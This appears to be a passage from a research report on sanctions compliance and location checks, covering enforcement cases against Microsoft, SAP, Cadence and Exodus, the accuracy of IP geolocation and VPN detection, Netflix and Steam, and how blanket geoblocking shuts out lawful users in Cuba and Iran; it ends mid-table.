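In one instance, some employees of Microsoft Russia got around screening that had worked. OFAC had listed Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company, in 2014. Microsoft screened one of the company's subsidiaries and turned it down as a customer. The employees then arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym. Other parts of Microsoft received a false name, so a more sensitive matching tool would probably have made no difference.

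The two organisations in the BIS case got their software in other ways. Employees in Russia ordered licences for Glavgosekspertiza in the names of parties not on the Entity List. They obtained licences for United Shipbuilding by adding them to the agreements of its unlisted affiliates. An affiliate might lawfully have bought software for itself, but these licences were for the parent. Checking the affiliate's name would not have alerted a reviewer, but an unexplained rise in the number of licences might have.

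HSF Kramer's *BIS and OFAC reach sanctions settlement with Microsoft* (2023) reports that employees exchanged emails with each other and with outside distributors about the listed organisations' access to the software. BIS concluded that they had "discussed circumventing restrictions" by selling to unlisted affiliates.

In a statement, Microsoft blamed "screening failures and infractions of a few employees" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Microsoft to Pay $3.3 Million to Settle Export Controls, Sanctions Violations*, 2023). OFAC described both kinds of failure but did not divide the 1,339 apparent violations between them, so we cannot tell how much of the problem better systems would have prevented.

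OFAC found internal messages showing that SAP product managers and managers of its foreign subsidiaries had overseen sales to the front companies, knowing that these would supply Iranian firms. SAP personnel also travelled to Iran to secure sales. The Justice Department says senior leaders of SAP's own Dubai subsidiary knew where the software was going, while BIS refers instead to senior leaders of an SAP reseller there. If the Justice Department is right, stricter vetting of resellers would not have been enough.

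Resellers earn money from completed sales, and sales staff commonly have targets to meet. These incentives could plausibly explain what happened at SAP and Microsoft, but the sanctions settlements contain no details about how the people involved were paid. There is more direct evidence about pay in the case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software that agreed in 2025 to plead guilty and pay over $140 million.

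According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary conspired between 2015 and 2021 to supply China's National University of Defense Technology without licences. The university was on the Entity List and bought under an alias, Central South CAD Center. Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* notes that Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the restriction on the day BIS listed the university. The subsidiary kept selling to the university for about five years afterwards.

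Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* adds that at least one employee told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. Some employees earned commissions that encouraged them to meet sales quotas, and one officer was responsible for the entire export compliance programme. More training would have done little to stop employees who already understood the rule well enough to hide the customer's name.

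### What the companies paid

Several agencies penalized each company for overlapping conduct, so adding up the announced penalties gives too high a total:

| Company | Agency | Amount set | Credit | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Justice Department | $5,140,000 | None | $5,140,000 |
| SAP | BIS | $3,290,000 | None | $3,290,000 |
| SAP | OFAC | $2,132,174 | $2,132,174 | $0 |
| Microsoft | OFAC | $2,980,266 | None | $2,980,266 |
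| Microsoft | BIS | $624,013 | $276,382 | $347,631 |

SAP paid $8.43 million in total, and Microsoft about $3.33 million. OFAC treated its penalty against SAP as satisfied by the company's larger payments to the other two agencies. BIS gave Microsoft a credit on the condition that the company complied with its OFAC agreement.

The $5.14 million SAP paid the Justice Department was all the revenue it earned from the illegal downloads and cloud services. The department described the exports as wilful, which can make them a crime, but it did not prosecute or add a fine because SAP had disclosed the conduct, cooperated and fixed its controls. The department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of Its Software Products* describes the agreement as the first under the department's policy for companies that report such violations themselves.

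In total, SAP paid about $1.64 for every dollar it had earned, while Microsoft paid about 27 cents for every dollar of the sales and services in OFAC's case. OFAC judged both cases non-egregious and credited both companies for disclosure, but it raised SAP's base penalty of $1.3 million by 62% and halved Microsoft's base penalty of nearly $6 million. The increase did not add to what SAP paid, because its other payments covered it. OFAC did not publish the weight it gave each factor, but one clear difference is that SAP's leaders had received the audit findings, whereas OFAC saw no evidence that Microsoft's management or US offices knew of the violations at the time.

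### What changed, and whether it worked

SAP spent more than $27 million on fixing its compliance failures, over three times what it paid the agencies. It introduced geoblocking, shut off thousands of cloud users in Iran and automated its screening of cloud customers against sanctions lists. It audited its resellers, suspended those that had sold to Iran-affiliated customers and required an outside auditor to review resellers' proposed sales. SAP also expanded its training, hired about 15 compliance specialists and dismissed five employees. It required newly acquired companies to adopt geoblocking and its export control team to take part before any acquisition. The Justice Department credited SAP with these measures but did not give the cost of each.

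The public evidence on SAP's geoblocking is mixed. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the block "ensures" that users in sanctioned places cannot download through SAP's authorised channels. But BIS found that some of the front companies had evaded it by making their downloads appear to come from a permitted country. Three of the 14 companies bought their first licences after the block began in July 2015, and users in Iran made 828 downloads through them. Unless those downloads were made before the licences were bought, the block failed to stop them.

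Nine of the 21 licence sales in BIS's table, with about 45% of the licence revenue, also took place after July 2015. The largest, for $1.35 million, came in September 2016. One front company bought a licence in December 2017, three months after SAP reported itself. Geoblocking was a suitable control for the multinational customers, because their staff in Iran had no obvious reason to hide their location. To stop the front companies, SAP had to investigate the resellers and cut off the accounts.

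There is less evidence about the later measures. The 2021 settlement required SAP to send three internal audits to BIS, with copies to the Justice Department, but not to publish them. SAP (2021) stressed that the agencies had not imposed an outside monitor. That decision reflected the agencies' confidence in SAP's fixes at the time of the settlement, before most of the audit period had passed.

A bribery case later led SAP to change how it paid for sales. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), SAP accepted responsibility for schemes to bribe officials in South Africa and Indonesia. The agreement credits SAP with ending third-party sales commissions worldwide, banning all sales commissions on public-sector contracts in high-risk markets, and adjusting employees' pay to fit its compliance goals. SAP had also built a team to audit partners and suppliers.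 None of the published fixes in the Iran case had dealt with pay. The new rules removed one reason to sell to a forbidden customer, but the agreement has no data on whether such sales fell.

Microsoft closed the blocked parties' accounts and deactivated their licence keys so they could no longer activate the software. It began screening customers from their first contact and kept screening them afterwards, instead of only at each transaction. It also built a team that covers 16 foreign languages to investigate possible matches, which shared its findings with a vendor of sanctions data. Microsoft disciplined or dismissed the employees involved in Russia. Its compliance staff report to senior management and are independent of the sales and marketing departments they oversee.

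Microsoft cut the number of resellers it used for Russia and vetted those it kept. A special desk had to approve service contracts after examining the final customer and the structure of the deal. These measures were aimed directly at the reseller problem, but their best test ended when Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022.

OFAC lists these measures but does not report how many blocked customers they caught or missed. The strongest evidence that Microsoft could find such customers is its investigation of past sales, which it started on its own initiative. The company went through thousands of transactions, researched who owned its customers and had more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers read the relevant correspondence. This worked, but few companies could afford to examine every sale that way.

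## Location checks and VPNs: Exodus, Netflix and Steam

SAP's block on downloads to Iran relied on IP geolocation, the usual way for an online service to keep out a whole country. Ramon Lobato's *The Proxy Wars*, a chapter of *Netflix Nations* (2019), puts the price at a fraction of a cent per lookup. IP geolocation almost always identifies the right country for people who aren't hiding their location. It is much less reliable for people who hide it with a VPN, which costs about $5 to $15 a month.

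### How an internet address gets a location

Internet providers hold addresses in blocks and assign them to customers. The addresses do not contain a location, so several firms sell databases that match the blocks to places. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) explains that these firms use registration records, network routing data, locations that network operators publish, and timing measurements. The firms usually group neighbouring addresses and give each group a single location, which they have to keep updating because providers constantly reassign addresses.

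Reply times can prove that a location database entry is wrong. Light travels through optical fibre at about 204 km per millisecond. If a computer in Frankfurt contacts an address and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,040 km there and back, so the address is within 1,020 km of Frankfurt. A database that places it in Tehran, more than 3,500 km away, must be wrong. A slow reply proves very little, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby computer.

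Marques and Gasser applied this test to four databases, using data from June 30, 2026. Across the databases, between 93.6% and 98.7% of country estimates were physically possible for IPv4, the older kind of internet address, and between 80.7% and 89.0% for IPv6, the newer kind. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database scored highest for both kinds of address. Their sample included many routers and data-centre machines, so these figures don't show how often a company would place a customer in the wrong country.

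*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. It compared databases from the same four firms with 37,302 observations in 175 countries, from schools and volunteers' measuring devices at known locations. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time, but locations within the right country were often inaccurate. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. In Africa, about two-thirds or more of the estimates were off by over 100 km.

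An error of 200 km rarely matters for a ban on all of Iran, but it matters a great deal for a ban on Crimea. The United States embargoes only parts of Ukraine, so an error of that size could move a phone across a boundary in either direction. Even a low rate of country errors can affect many people. If a database placed 0.5% of a service's 10 million users in the wrong country, that would be 50,000 people, though only those placed in a banned country would lose access. The errors also cluster. For example, two of the databases placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States.

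Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because these probably belonged to VPNs or shared connections. Their low error rate therefore applies only to ordinary users on ordinary connections.

### VPNs and borrowed home connections

When somebody in Iran connects through a VPN server in Amsterdam, the website receives the server's address. The geolocation database may already list that address correctly, so a more accurate database would not help. Lobato quotes a representative of Akamai, a seller of geolocation data, who said in 2004 that the method was designed for the 99% of people who are "just at home surfing", not for those trying to evade it.

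Many VPN customers share a small number of IP addresses, so a service can collect those addresses and block them all. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, describes how Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, builds such a list. Cloudflare takes addresses from public directories, and it also subscribes to VPN services and records the addresses they assign to it. The list needs constant updating because VPN companies can get new addresses.

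Services can also look for inconsistencies in a customer's details. A customer might connect from a Dutch IP address but pay with a card from a Turkish bank, give a Turkish phone number and use a device set to Istanbul time. This could be someone in Turkey using a VPN, or a Turkish student who moved to Amsterdam last month. One mismatch is weak evidence and several are stronger, but travellers and migrants tend to have several at once.

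Residential proxies are harder to list. They send traffic through addresses that internet providers have assigned to customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). Some householders knowingly rent out their connections, while others have a phone or other device taken over by malware. In either case, the address belongs to a real household in the permitted country. Reuters reported in *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) that Google took down internet domains belonging to one such network in January 2026, in an effort to protect millions of consumer devices.

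Timing sometimes exposes these proxies too. A secure connection begins with a basic link, followed by an exchange of encryption keys. Many proxies complete the link themselves but pass the key exchange to the distant user, so the second stage takes noticeably longer than the first. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) cites research showing that the difference is often large enough to identify proxy traffic. The difference shows that somebody is relaying the connection, but not which country the user is in.

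### Innocent users at shared addresses

Blocking a suspicious address also blocks everyone else who uses it. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, a practice called carrier-grade address sharing. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. If a thousand households share an address and one of them runs a proxy, a service that blocks the address also blocks the other 999.

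Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, used a week of records from Akamai's worldwide network to measure how common these addresses are. Only 1% to 3% of active IPv4 addresses were heavily shared, but they produced 25% to 54% of IPv4 traffic, depending on the country. Of that shared-address traffic, 82% came from ordinary internet providers and 14% from cloud companies, and most of the cloud traffic came from proxy services. A service can therefore refuse cloud addresses without turning away many households, though it will also turn away people who use a proxy or VPN for privacy or work.

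There is some evidence that users at shared addresses already get worse treatment. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers applied rate limits, which slow or refuse requests from an address that sends too many, three times as often to shared addresses as to others. Yet on average, a smaller proportion of the traffic from shared addresses was automated (7% against 13.1%). Rate limits are not location blocks, but both affect everyone behind an address. The burden falls more heavily on poorer regions. African providers rely on address sharing more than most and put more people behind each address.

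Cloudflare trained software to distinguish shared household addresses from VPNs and proxies, and it was 98% accurate on test data. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as shared household ones, so a company that used it to avoid blocking households would let some VPN users through.

### Exodus

Exodus, the wallet company whose penalty calculation appears above, gave away its software and earned a fee when users traded digital assets through outside exchanges. Its terms of use barred people in embargoed countries. According to OFAC (2025), for much of the period Exodus had no practical way to keep them out and did not train its staff on the ban.

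In April 2018 one of the exchanges announced that it would restrict its services by country, then began blocking internet addresses in Iran. Exodus's support staff received many messages from users in Iran who had not expected the block and could no longer trade. On May 16 the chief executive said in answer to a question about these users that the exchange was probably complying with US sanctions.

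Four days later, a support worker explained the restriction to a user in Iran and added that some Iranian customers were still trading through a VPN. On May 24, another told a user that Exodus simply forwarded the customer's internet address to the exchange, so if the customer used a VPN, the exchange "will not be able to detect you are from Iran". The exchange had put some effort into setting up the block, but customers could learn how to get around it by emailing Exodus support.

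The 254 apparent violations ran from October 17, 2017, to January 4, 2019. On the 12 occasions that OFAC judged egregious, staff told users that exchanges refused Iranians because of US sanctions or US law, but still recommended a VPN. OFAC called this wilful and reckless.

OFAC announced a $3,103,360 settlement with Exodus on December 16, 2025. Exodus had to pay $2,473,360 and could spend the remaining $630,000 on sanctions controls. Under the *Settlement Agreement*, Exodus must account for that spending by November 30, 2027, and pay any amount that OFAC does not accept.

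Most of Exodus's support staff were independent contractors, many of them outside the United States. They recommended VPNs to customers everywhere for privacy and security. They also recommended them to customers in Iran as a way around the Iranian government's internet restrictions. This routine advice helped customers in Iran evade sanctions, and nobody had told the staff when not to give it. Exodus did not ask outside lawyers about its obligations until December 2018.

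The exchange could have caught some of these users by detecting VPNs. Exodus didn't need detection software, because the users had said in support messages where they were. Searching those messages for the word "Iran" would presumably have found most of them.

### Location data that companies held and did not use

OFAC settled three similar cases with companies that deal in digital assets. In each case, the problem was that the company had location data and didn't check it, not that it failed to find a user's real location behind a VPN.

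| Company | Settled | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | Settlement | Location data held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | December 2020 | 183 | $9,128 | $98,830 | Internet addresses from logins |
| BitPay | February 2021 | 2,102 | About $129,000 | $507,375 | Buyers' contact details and, from November 2017, internet addresses |
| ShapeShift | September 2025 | 17,183 | $12.6 million | $750,000 | Internet addresses |

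BitGo, which provides digital wallets, recorded the internet address of each login to protect accounts against intruders. From April 2018 it also asked new customers which country they were in, and it generally believed the answer. OFAC (2020) held that the login records gave BitGo reason to know that some users were in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. (One sentence of OFAC's notice gives the settlement as $93,830, but the heading and the opening both say $98,830.)

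BitPay, which processes digital-currency payments for merchants, screened the merchants carefully but not their buyers, even though it sometimes had a buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number. According to OFAC (2021), BitPay afterwards required photo identification and a selfie from buyers paying invoices of $3,000 or more. The average transaction in the case was worth about $61, so the new requirement would have applied to few of those transactions.

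BitPay also began blocking internet addresses in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. OFAC's description of the block does not mention Crimea, although the case included buyers there, and OFAC does not explain why. One possible reason is that it is difficult to locate people within a country. BitPay also started checking postal addresses when merchants supplied them.

ShapeShift conceded that IP addresses were the "only available indicator" it collected of its users' locations. It began screening only after OFAC sent it a subpoena. Of its 17,183 exchanges with users in sanctioned countries, 16,839 involved Iran. ShapeShift paid less than 2% of the $39.5 million base penalty, partly because it had closed and had little money left.

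Choosing not to collect location data would not prevent a company from violating sanctions, because liability is strict and does not depend on whether the company knew where its users were. In the ShapeShift case, OFAC (2025) also says companies should ensure that such data is "gathered and employed" in proportion to their risks.

The counts in these cases are probably too low. BitGo's 183 transactions came from people whose IP addresses were in sanctioned places, and ShapeShift also had only IP addresses as evidence of location. Anyone in a sanctioned place who connected through a VPN server in a permitted country would not appear in either total.

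### Netflix and the studios

Netflix had commercial reasons both to tolerate VPNs and to block them. Studios license films country by country, so the Netflix catalogue varies by location. Lobato estimates that several hundred thousand Australians used a VPN and a false US address to sign up for the American service between 2010 and 2015. Netflix broke no embargo by serving them, and it collected their subscription fees. Lobato argues that they also raised its reported number of American subscribers and its share price.

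The studios objected because they could no longer promise a local broadcaster that it alone would show a programme. Leaked Sony Pictures emails described Netflix as reluctant to fix its "very leaky" location checks. In April 2015, Netflix's head of content, Ted Sarandos, compared blocking VPNs to whack-a-mole, and its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said VPN use was very hard to detect.

Netflix changed its policy within a year. In January 2016 it expanded to 190 countries, so most people no longer needed a VPN to get the service at all. About a week later, it announced that proxies would stop working (Fortune, January 14, 2016). Little happened for several weeks, but over the last weekend of February users found that their VPNs no longer gave them foreign catalogues (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Netflix Is Now Successfully Blocking People From Bypassing Region Settings*).

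Netflix blocked VPNs using a list of their known addresses, which it kept adding to. VPN companies responded with new addresses, and some sold addresses that only one customer used. Lobato and a colleague tested a range of unblocking services in 2016 and found that most could still reach the American catalogue, but few did so reliably. Many casual viewers gave up because getting around the block had become too much trouble. In October 2016, Hastings called Netflix "very successful" at inhibiting VPNs and credited the studios with helping to find the technology.

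Neither Hastings nor Lobato gives figures for VPN use before and after the block, so its effect is hard to measure. But it clearly satisfied the studios, and it could do that without stopping everyone, as long as evasion was more annoying than the extra films were worth. The speed of the change also suggests that Netflix mainly lacked a reason to act in 2015, since lists of VPN addresses were not new.

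Fullagar wrote in the January announcement, *Evolving Proxy Detection as a Global Service*, that Netflix was confident the change would not affect members who did not use proxies, but it soon did. On March 1, 2016, Stephens asked Netflix for help in *Netflix VPN Detection Issues*, a post to a mailing list for network operators. His company supplied internet access to several large residential communities, and Netflix had been treating all of them as VPN users since the previous afternoon.

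### Home addresses in the 2021 block

By 2021 some unblocking services were using residential IP addresses, which made their customers look like ordinary subscribers at home, according to TechRadar's *Netflix blocks residential IP addresses during its latest VPN crackdown*. That August, Netflix began blocking residential addresses too. Subscribers without a VPN complained that films and series had disappeared from their catalogue.

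Slashdot's *Netflix Intensifies 'VPN Ban' and Targets Residential IP-Addresses Too*, which reprints a report by the news site TorrentFreak, includes an estimate that "hundreds of thousands" of legitimate subscribers were affected. The estimate came from a VPN company whose own addresses Netflix had just blocked, and TorrentFreak could not verify it. Netflix acknowledged that it had blocked some people inadvertently and said it was working to restore their access. It advised one of them to ask their internet provider whether their address had been associated with a VPN. Two other VPN companies said they had got around the new block within a day.

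Small internet providers had particular trouble because their customers shared addresses. Hammett (2021), in *The great Netflix vpn debacle!*, quotes another network operator, Mark Andrews, suggesting that providers move their customers' streaming traffic to IPv6. Hsu and colleagues found that sharing on this scale is rare among home internet providers that use IPv6, so fewer neighbours would be affected by one person's proxy. The move might not improve location estimates, which were worse for IPv6 in Marques and Gasser's test.

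Netflix had by then limited the damage from its own mistakes. Since 2020 it had let VPN users watch the programmes for which it held worldwide rights and had hidden only the rest, so a misidentified subscriber lost part of the catalogue but kept the account. Some people using the AI model Claude through VPNs faced a much harsher penalty in 2026, which was suspension. A company enforcing an embargo generally can't offer Netflix's compromise, because the law forbids it to provide almost any service to the banned country.

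### Steam

Steam, an online PC game shop owned by the American company Valve, had to stop people from falsely claiming to live in countries where games were cheaper. Publishers set different prices for different countries, and for years a new game cost far less in Argentina or Turkey than in the United States or Germany. A buyer in Germany who spent a few minutes using a VPN to appear to be in Argentina could save most of the price on a single purchase and keep the same game permanently.

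Valve came to require customers who wanted to change their account's country to complete a purchase with a payment method from the new country. In June 2021 it also limited such changes to one every three months, which made it impractical to switch countries each time a game was cheaper elsewhere.

Later price changes left users with less to gain from a false address. In October 2022 Valve raised the prices it recommends to publishers for many countries, with especially steep increases for Argentina and Turkey. On November 20, 2023, it replaced Argentine peso and Turkish lira prices with regional prices in US dollars. Valve said unstable exchange rates had made it hard for publishers to keep their prices current, so the switch should not be read purely as a measure against false residents. Many games also became much more expensive for genuine customers in both countries.

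Valve had also used location checks in a way that was later ruled illegal. It supplied publishers with activation keys, which are codes that unlock games bought outside Steam. Customers could activate the keys for about 100 games only in a group of eight central and eastern European countries, such as Poland and Czechia. On January 20, 2021, the European Commission found that this illegally divided the EU's single market and fined Valve and five publishers a total of €7.8 million. Valve's share was about €1.6 million. The publishers got reductions for cooperating, but Valve did not. Valve appealed, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2023.

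A company that must block Iran under American law may therefore be breaking European law if it uses the same software to stop German buyers from getting Polish prices. The Commission objected to agreements that stopped a German customer from using a copy bought in Poland, not to charging different prices in the two countries.

### Why payment is harder to fake than a connection

Valve has not published figures on how many people it stopped from lying about where they live, so the case for checking payment rests mostly on a foreign bank card being harder to get than a foreign internet address. Anyone can get the address in minutes for a few dollars. To get the card, a person usually has to satisfy a bank that must by law identify its customers and often asks for a local address. A shop that checks the card's country benefits from the bank's checks without having to inspect identity documents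 itself.

A card also belongs to one person, so if Steam refuses a German card on an Argentine account, it affects only that customer. If Netflix refuses an internet address, it could affect a whole housing estate. A VPN company that loses an address can replace it for all its customers at once, but each buyer whose card is rejected has to find another.

Payment checks still wrongly refuse migrants who use a bank in their home country, and they miss people who evade the restrictions by having friends abroad pay for them. SAP's cloud users in Iran would have passed a payment check because customers in other countries had bought the subscriptions.

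Netflix could not have satisfied the studios by checking bank cards, because the studios' licences depend on where a person watches. Hastings gave the example of Disney films for which Netflix had not won the British rights. British subscribers were not supposed to watch them through the Canadian or American catalogue. Steam mainly needed to know where a customer lived and shopped, and a bank card is good evidence of that.

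Digital-asset companies had little choice in how to locate their customers. Exodus gave its wallet away, so it had no payment details to check. ShapeShift's customers paid in digital assets, which aren't tied to a bank or billing country, so their internet addresses were the only indication of where they were.

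## Iran and Cuba: people shut out and the substitutes they use

A location check can identify a user's country correctly and still turn away someone the company may legally serve. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran have exceptions for many internet services, but a lot of companies ignore the exceptions and block both countries entirely. More accurate geolocation can't correct this, because the companies intend to refuse everyone there.

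### Websites that block Cuba

In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) measured how many popular websites refuse visitors from Cuba. They took a ranking of the 10,000 most visited domains (website names such as spotify.com) and added some that Cubans had reported as blocked, for a total of 10,093. From rented servers in the United States and Britain, they could reach 6,396. Many of the others were technical addresses that people never visit directly.

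In May 2023 the researchers ran the same tests from a home internet connection in Cuba. A site could fail to load because of a poor network, Cuban government censorship or the site itself. To distinguish these causes, the researchers retried failures that looked like network trouble and traced how far other failed connections had travelled. A connection that ended at the exchange point through which traffic leaves Cuba suggested censorship, and they identified 14 censored domains. A connection that ended near the site's own servers suggested that the site was refusing Cubans. If a page did load, they compared its length with that of the page outside visitors received, because a refusal notice usually differs greatly in length from the real page.

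They found 546 domains that blocked Cuba, about one in twelve of those that the outside servers could reach. Of these, 88% gave no informative notice. Some sent a bare "403 Forbidden" message. Others never answered, so the user saw the same error as on a bad connection. The dating site Match.com discloses its restriction in its terms of service, which people in Cuba can't open. (The study also counts 79 domains with an informative page, which would make the share without one 86%.)

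Some operators of the 546 domains had good reasons to block access. Banks face strict sanctions rules, and streaming companies may not hold the rights to show films in Cuba. Only 167 of the domains mentioned embargo compliance on their websites, so the researchers had to infer why the rest blocked access.

Free services are the clearest cases of over-blocking. Of the blocking domains in fields such as technology, business, communication and education, 44% offered a free version. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) gives the example of bioRxiv, a non-profit archive of biology papers that people who aren't blocked can read without an account. The polling company Gallup also blocked Cuba, so Cubans couldn't read its article on what Americans thought about normal relations with Cuba.

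*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018), an earlier worldwide study, had already found Cuba among the most heavily blocked countries, along with Iran, Syria and Sudan. It found 66 popular sites that blocked Cuba, but it counted only the standard refusal pages of large content delivery networks, companies that carry traffic for many websites. The higher count five years later therefore doesn't mean that blocking grew eightfold.

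Ablove and colleagues also sent questions to ten people in Cuba, found through personal and NGO contacts. Nine used tools to get around the blocks. One said this was illegal in Cuba, and another said it made the connection slower and more expensive. Seven knew of no local alternatives to the blocked services. Half the group worked in software or networks, yet people still had trouble telling who was blocking them. One listed a news site as refusing Cubans when the Cuban government was censoring it. Ten people with above-average technical skills can't represent the whole country, and most Cubans are probably less able to get around a block.

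### Why companies refuse lawful customers

OFAC often makes exceptions through a general licence, a standing permission that anyone may use without applying. In 2010 it allowed American companies to offer Cubans services such as email, messaging and web browsing if they were free to the public. In 2015 it extended the permission to paid services and authorized online courses separately. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that no free website should have to block all of Cuba.

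The permissions have conditions, however. An email provider can lawfully give Miguel Díaz-Canel, the head of Cuba's Communist Party, an account if the service is free and widely available, but it breaks the law if it sells him extra storage. A company that sells upgrades therefore needs some way to recognize prohibited officials. The licence for online courses covers teaching "at the undergraduate level or below", but it doesn't define the level, and universities often give the same lectures to undergraduates and graduate students.

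In May 2024 OFAC explained that companies could reasonably rely on what customers told them in the ordinary course of business. This should make it easier to check whether customers are officials, but the study's measurements were made a year earlier, so they can't show whether the guidance helped. Earlier permissions often had little effect. Time reported that Coursera, an online education company, blocked users in Cuba in 2014. OFAC authorized online courses the next year, yet the learning sites Udemy and Codecademy were still blocking Cuba in 2023.

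Oppenheimer and colleagues offer two explanations. Online companies have little experience with sanctions, and the wording of the licence may worry them. By giving permission for free services, OFAC implies that such services need permission, which it could later withdraw. A company would then have to design its site for future rules as well as current ones. A lawyer quoted in Access Now's *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) expected start-ups to avoid the legal fees and "just follow the embargo and be done with it". Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers studied websites and users and did not ask the companies why they acted as they did.

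Companies outside the United States sometimes do the same. Of the 546 blocking domains, 58 had owners registered in other countries. Six of these, including the Bank of Montreal, disclosed that they complied with the US embargo or were unavailable in Cuba.

### GitHub's restrictions and its licence for Iran

GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code, tried to restrict particular services instead of whole countries. In July 2019 it limited accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had tried "to do no more than what is required by the law", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019).

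According to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), people in Iran and Cuba lost access to private repositories, which are project folders that only invited users can see. They could still use public repositories and contribute to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. GitHub would reopen a private repository if its owner made it public. People with unfinished or commercial work therefore had to publish their code or lose access to it.

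GitHub based the restrictions on where people lived, not their nationality, and people could appeal mistakes. Under its current policy, which still restricts Crimea and two other regions of Ukraine, GitHub determines location from evidence such as internet addresses and payment history. It also warns that travelling to a sanctioned region may affect an account until the user leaves.

In *Advancing developer freedom* (January 2021), GitHub announced that it had obtained a licence from the US government to serve developers in Iran. This was a specific licence, which OFAC grants to one applicant for a particular activity. It covers free and paid services, both private and public, for individuals and organizations. People on the SDN List and certain government officials remain excluded. GitHub now generally serves Cuba as well.

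Iranian users may still be unable to buy a paid GitHub plan, even when it is legal, because the companies that process GitHub's payments may refuse payments from Iran. The licence covers GitHub's cloud services for storing and sharing code, but GitHub treats its AI coding assistant, Copilot, separately and does not sell it to Iran or Cuba without further authorization.

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 people who gave their location as Iran and had joined GitHub before the restrictions. About a third, 1,947, stopped contributing during the restrictions, and 96% of those later returned. But the sample excluded anyone who made no contributions in 2022, the year after the licence. This left out most people who gave up on GitHub for good, so a high return rate was almost inevitable.

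Another 3,748 people stayed active throughout. Fan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that they found ways around the restrictions, but many may not have needed to, since public repositories had stayed open. The finding that a third stopped is more informative, because it suggests that even fairly narrow restrictions drove many people away for a time, although the study has no data on why they left.

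### General License D-2

GitHub had to negotiate its own permission. OFAC issued General License D-2 on September 23, 2022, so that other companies would not have to do the same. Two days earlier, the Iranian government had cut off internet access for most of its 80 million citizens during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini at the hands of the morality police. D-2 replaced a licence that OFAC had not updated for more than eight years, according to Gibson Dunn (2022).

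The new licence, D-2, covers services for communicating over the internet, whether free or paid. JD Supra, a legal news site, says these include social networks, video conferencing, learning platforms, automated translation, web maps and user authentication. U.S. Treasury (2022) adds collaboration platforms and the cloud services that support such tools. Companies can apply for specific licences for anything else. GitHub welcomed D-2 and expected it to "open the door for other platforms".

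Many companies stayed out of the Iranian market. D-2 allows them to serve Iranians but doesn't require it, and they had made little use of the previous licence. A joint statement in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury’s New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran* complained that companies had refused to supply even products that were clearly legal under the old rules. Cloud providers were also expected to check that D-2 covered the tools they were supporting, and OFAC published guidance on those checks (Willkie, 2022).

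More than three years later, Jafarbeklou tested access from ordinary home connections in Tehran for *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026). In December 2025 Google's AI model Gemini returned a message that Iran was not supported. Google Cloud, the code-hosting site GitLab and Docker, a tool for packaging software, also refused connections. Jafarbeklou, a researcher in international law who lives in Iran, blames companies' excessive caution for nullifying the licence.

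That is probably true of some services, but D-2 is a licence for communications and doesn't clearly cover all of them. Jafarbeklou's examples include Autodesk's engineering simulation software. A company might reasonably doubt that a simulation program, or a cloud server that runs one, helps people communicate. It could apply for a specific licence, as GitHub did, but that takes time and money.

Opening a website to Iranian internet addresses wouldn't always be enough, either. Jafarbeklou found that OpenAI and some Google services might load but did not accept Iranian phone numbers for verification. A VPN doesn't help, because it doesn't supply a foreign phone number. Iranian banks have no access to SWIFT, the main international network for payment messages, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal don't operate in Iran. Even when OFAC permits a company to sell a paid service, customers in Iran may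 have no way to pay for it.

The Iranian government blocks much of the internet too. It imposed a blackout in January 2026 and another when war with the United States began on February 28. By May, the second blackout had lasted more than 70 days. American companies could not have restored access during those weeks by changing their policies.

Sudan provides some evidence that companies can be slow to return after most sanctions are lifted. The United States withdrew most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017, but in 2023 Access Now reported that people there still had difficulty using Apple's and Google's app stores and that paid apps remained mostly inaccessible.

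### Unofficial iPhone app stores in Iran

In most countries, iPhone users get their apps from Apple's own store, which requires an Apple account. Apple doesn't offer Iran as a country at registration, and it refuses connections from Iranian internet addresses. Khanlari and Rahmati (2026) argue in *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* that D-2 permits Apple to provide free and paid software to Iranians, but that these account rules still keep them out.

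Several businesses in Iran sell access to unofficial app stores instead. Khanlari and Rahmati collected data from three of them over five and a half months, from April to October 2025. They found 1,767 different apps, including 510 that were not in Apple's store. Another 159 were "cracked", meaning altered so that paid features worked without a subscription.

| | Store A | Store B | Store C |
|---|---|---|---|
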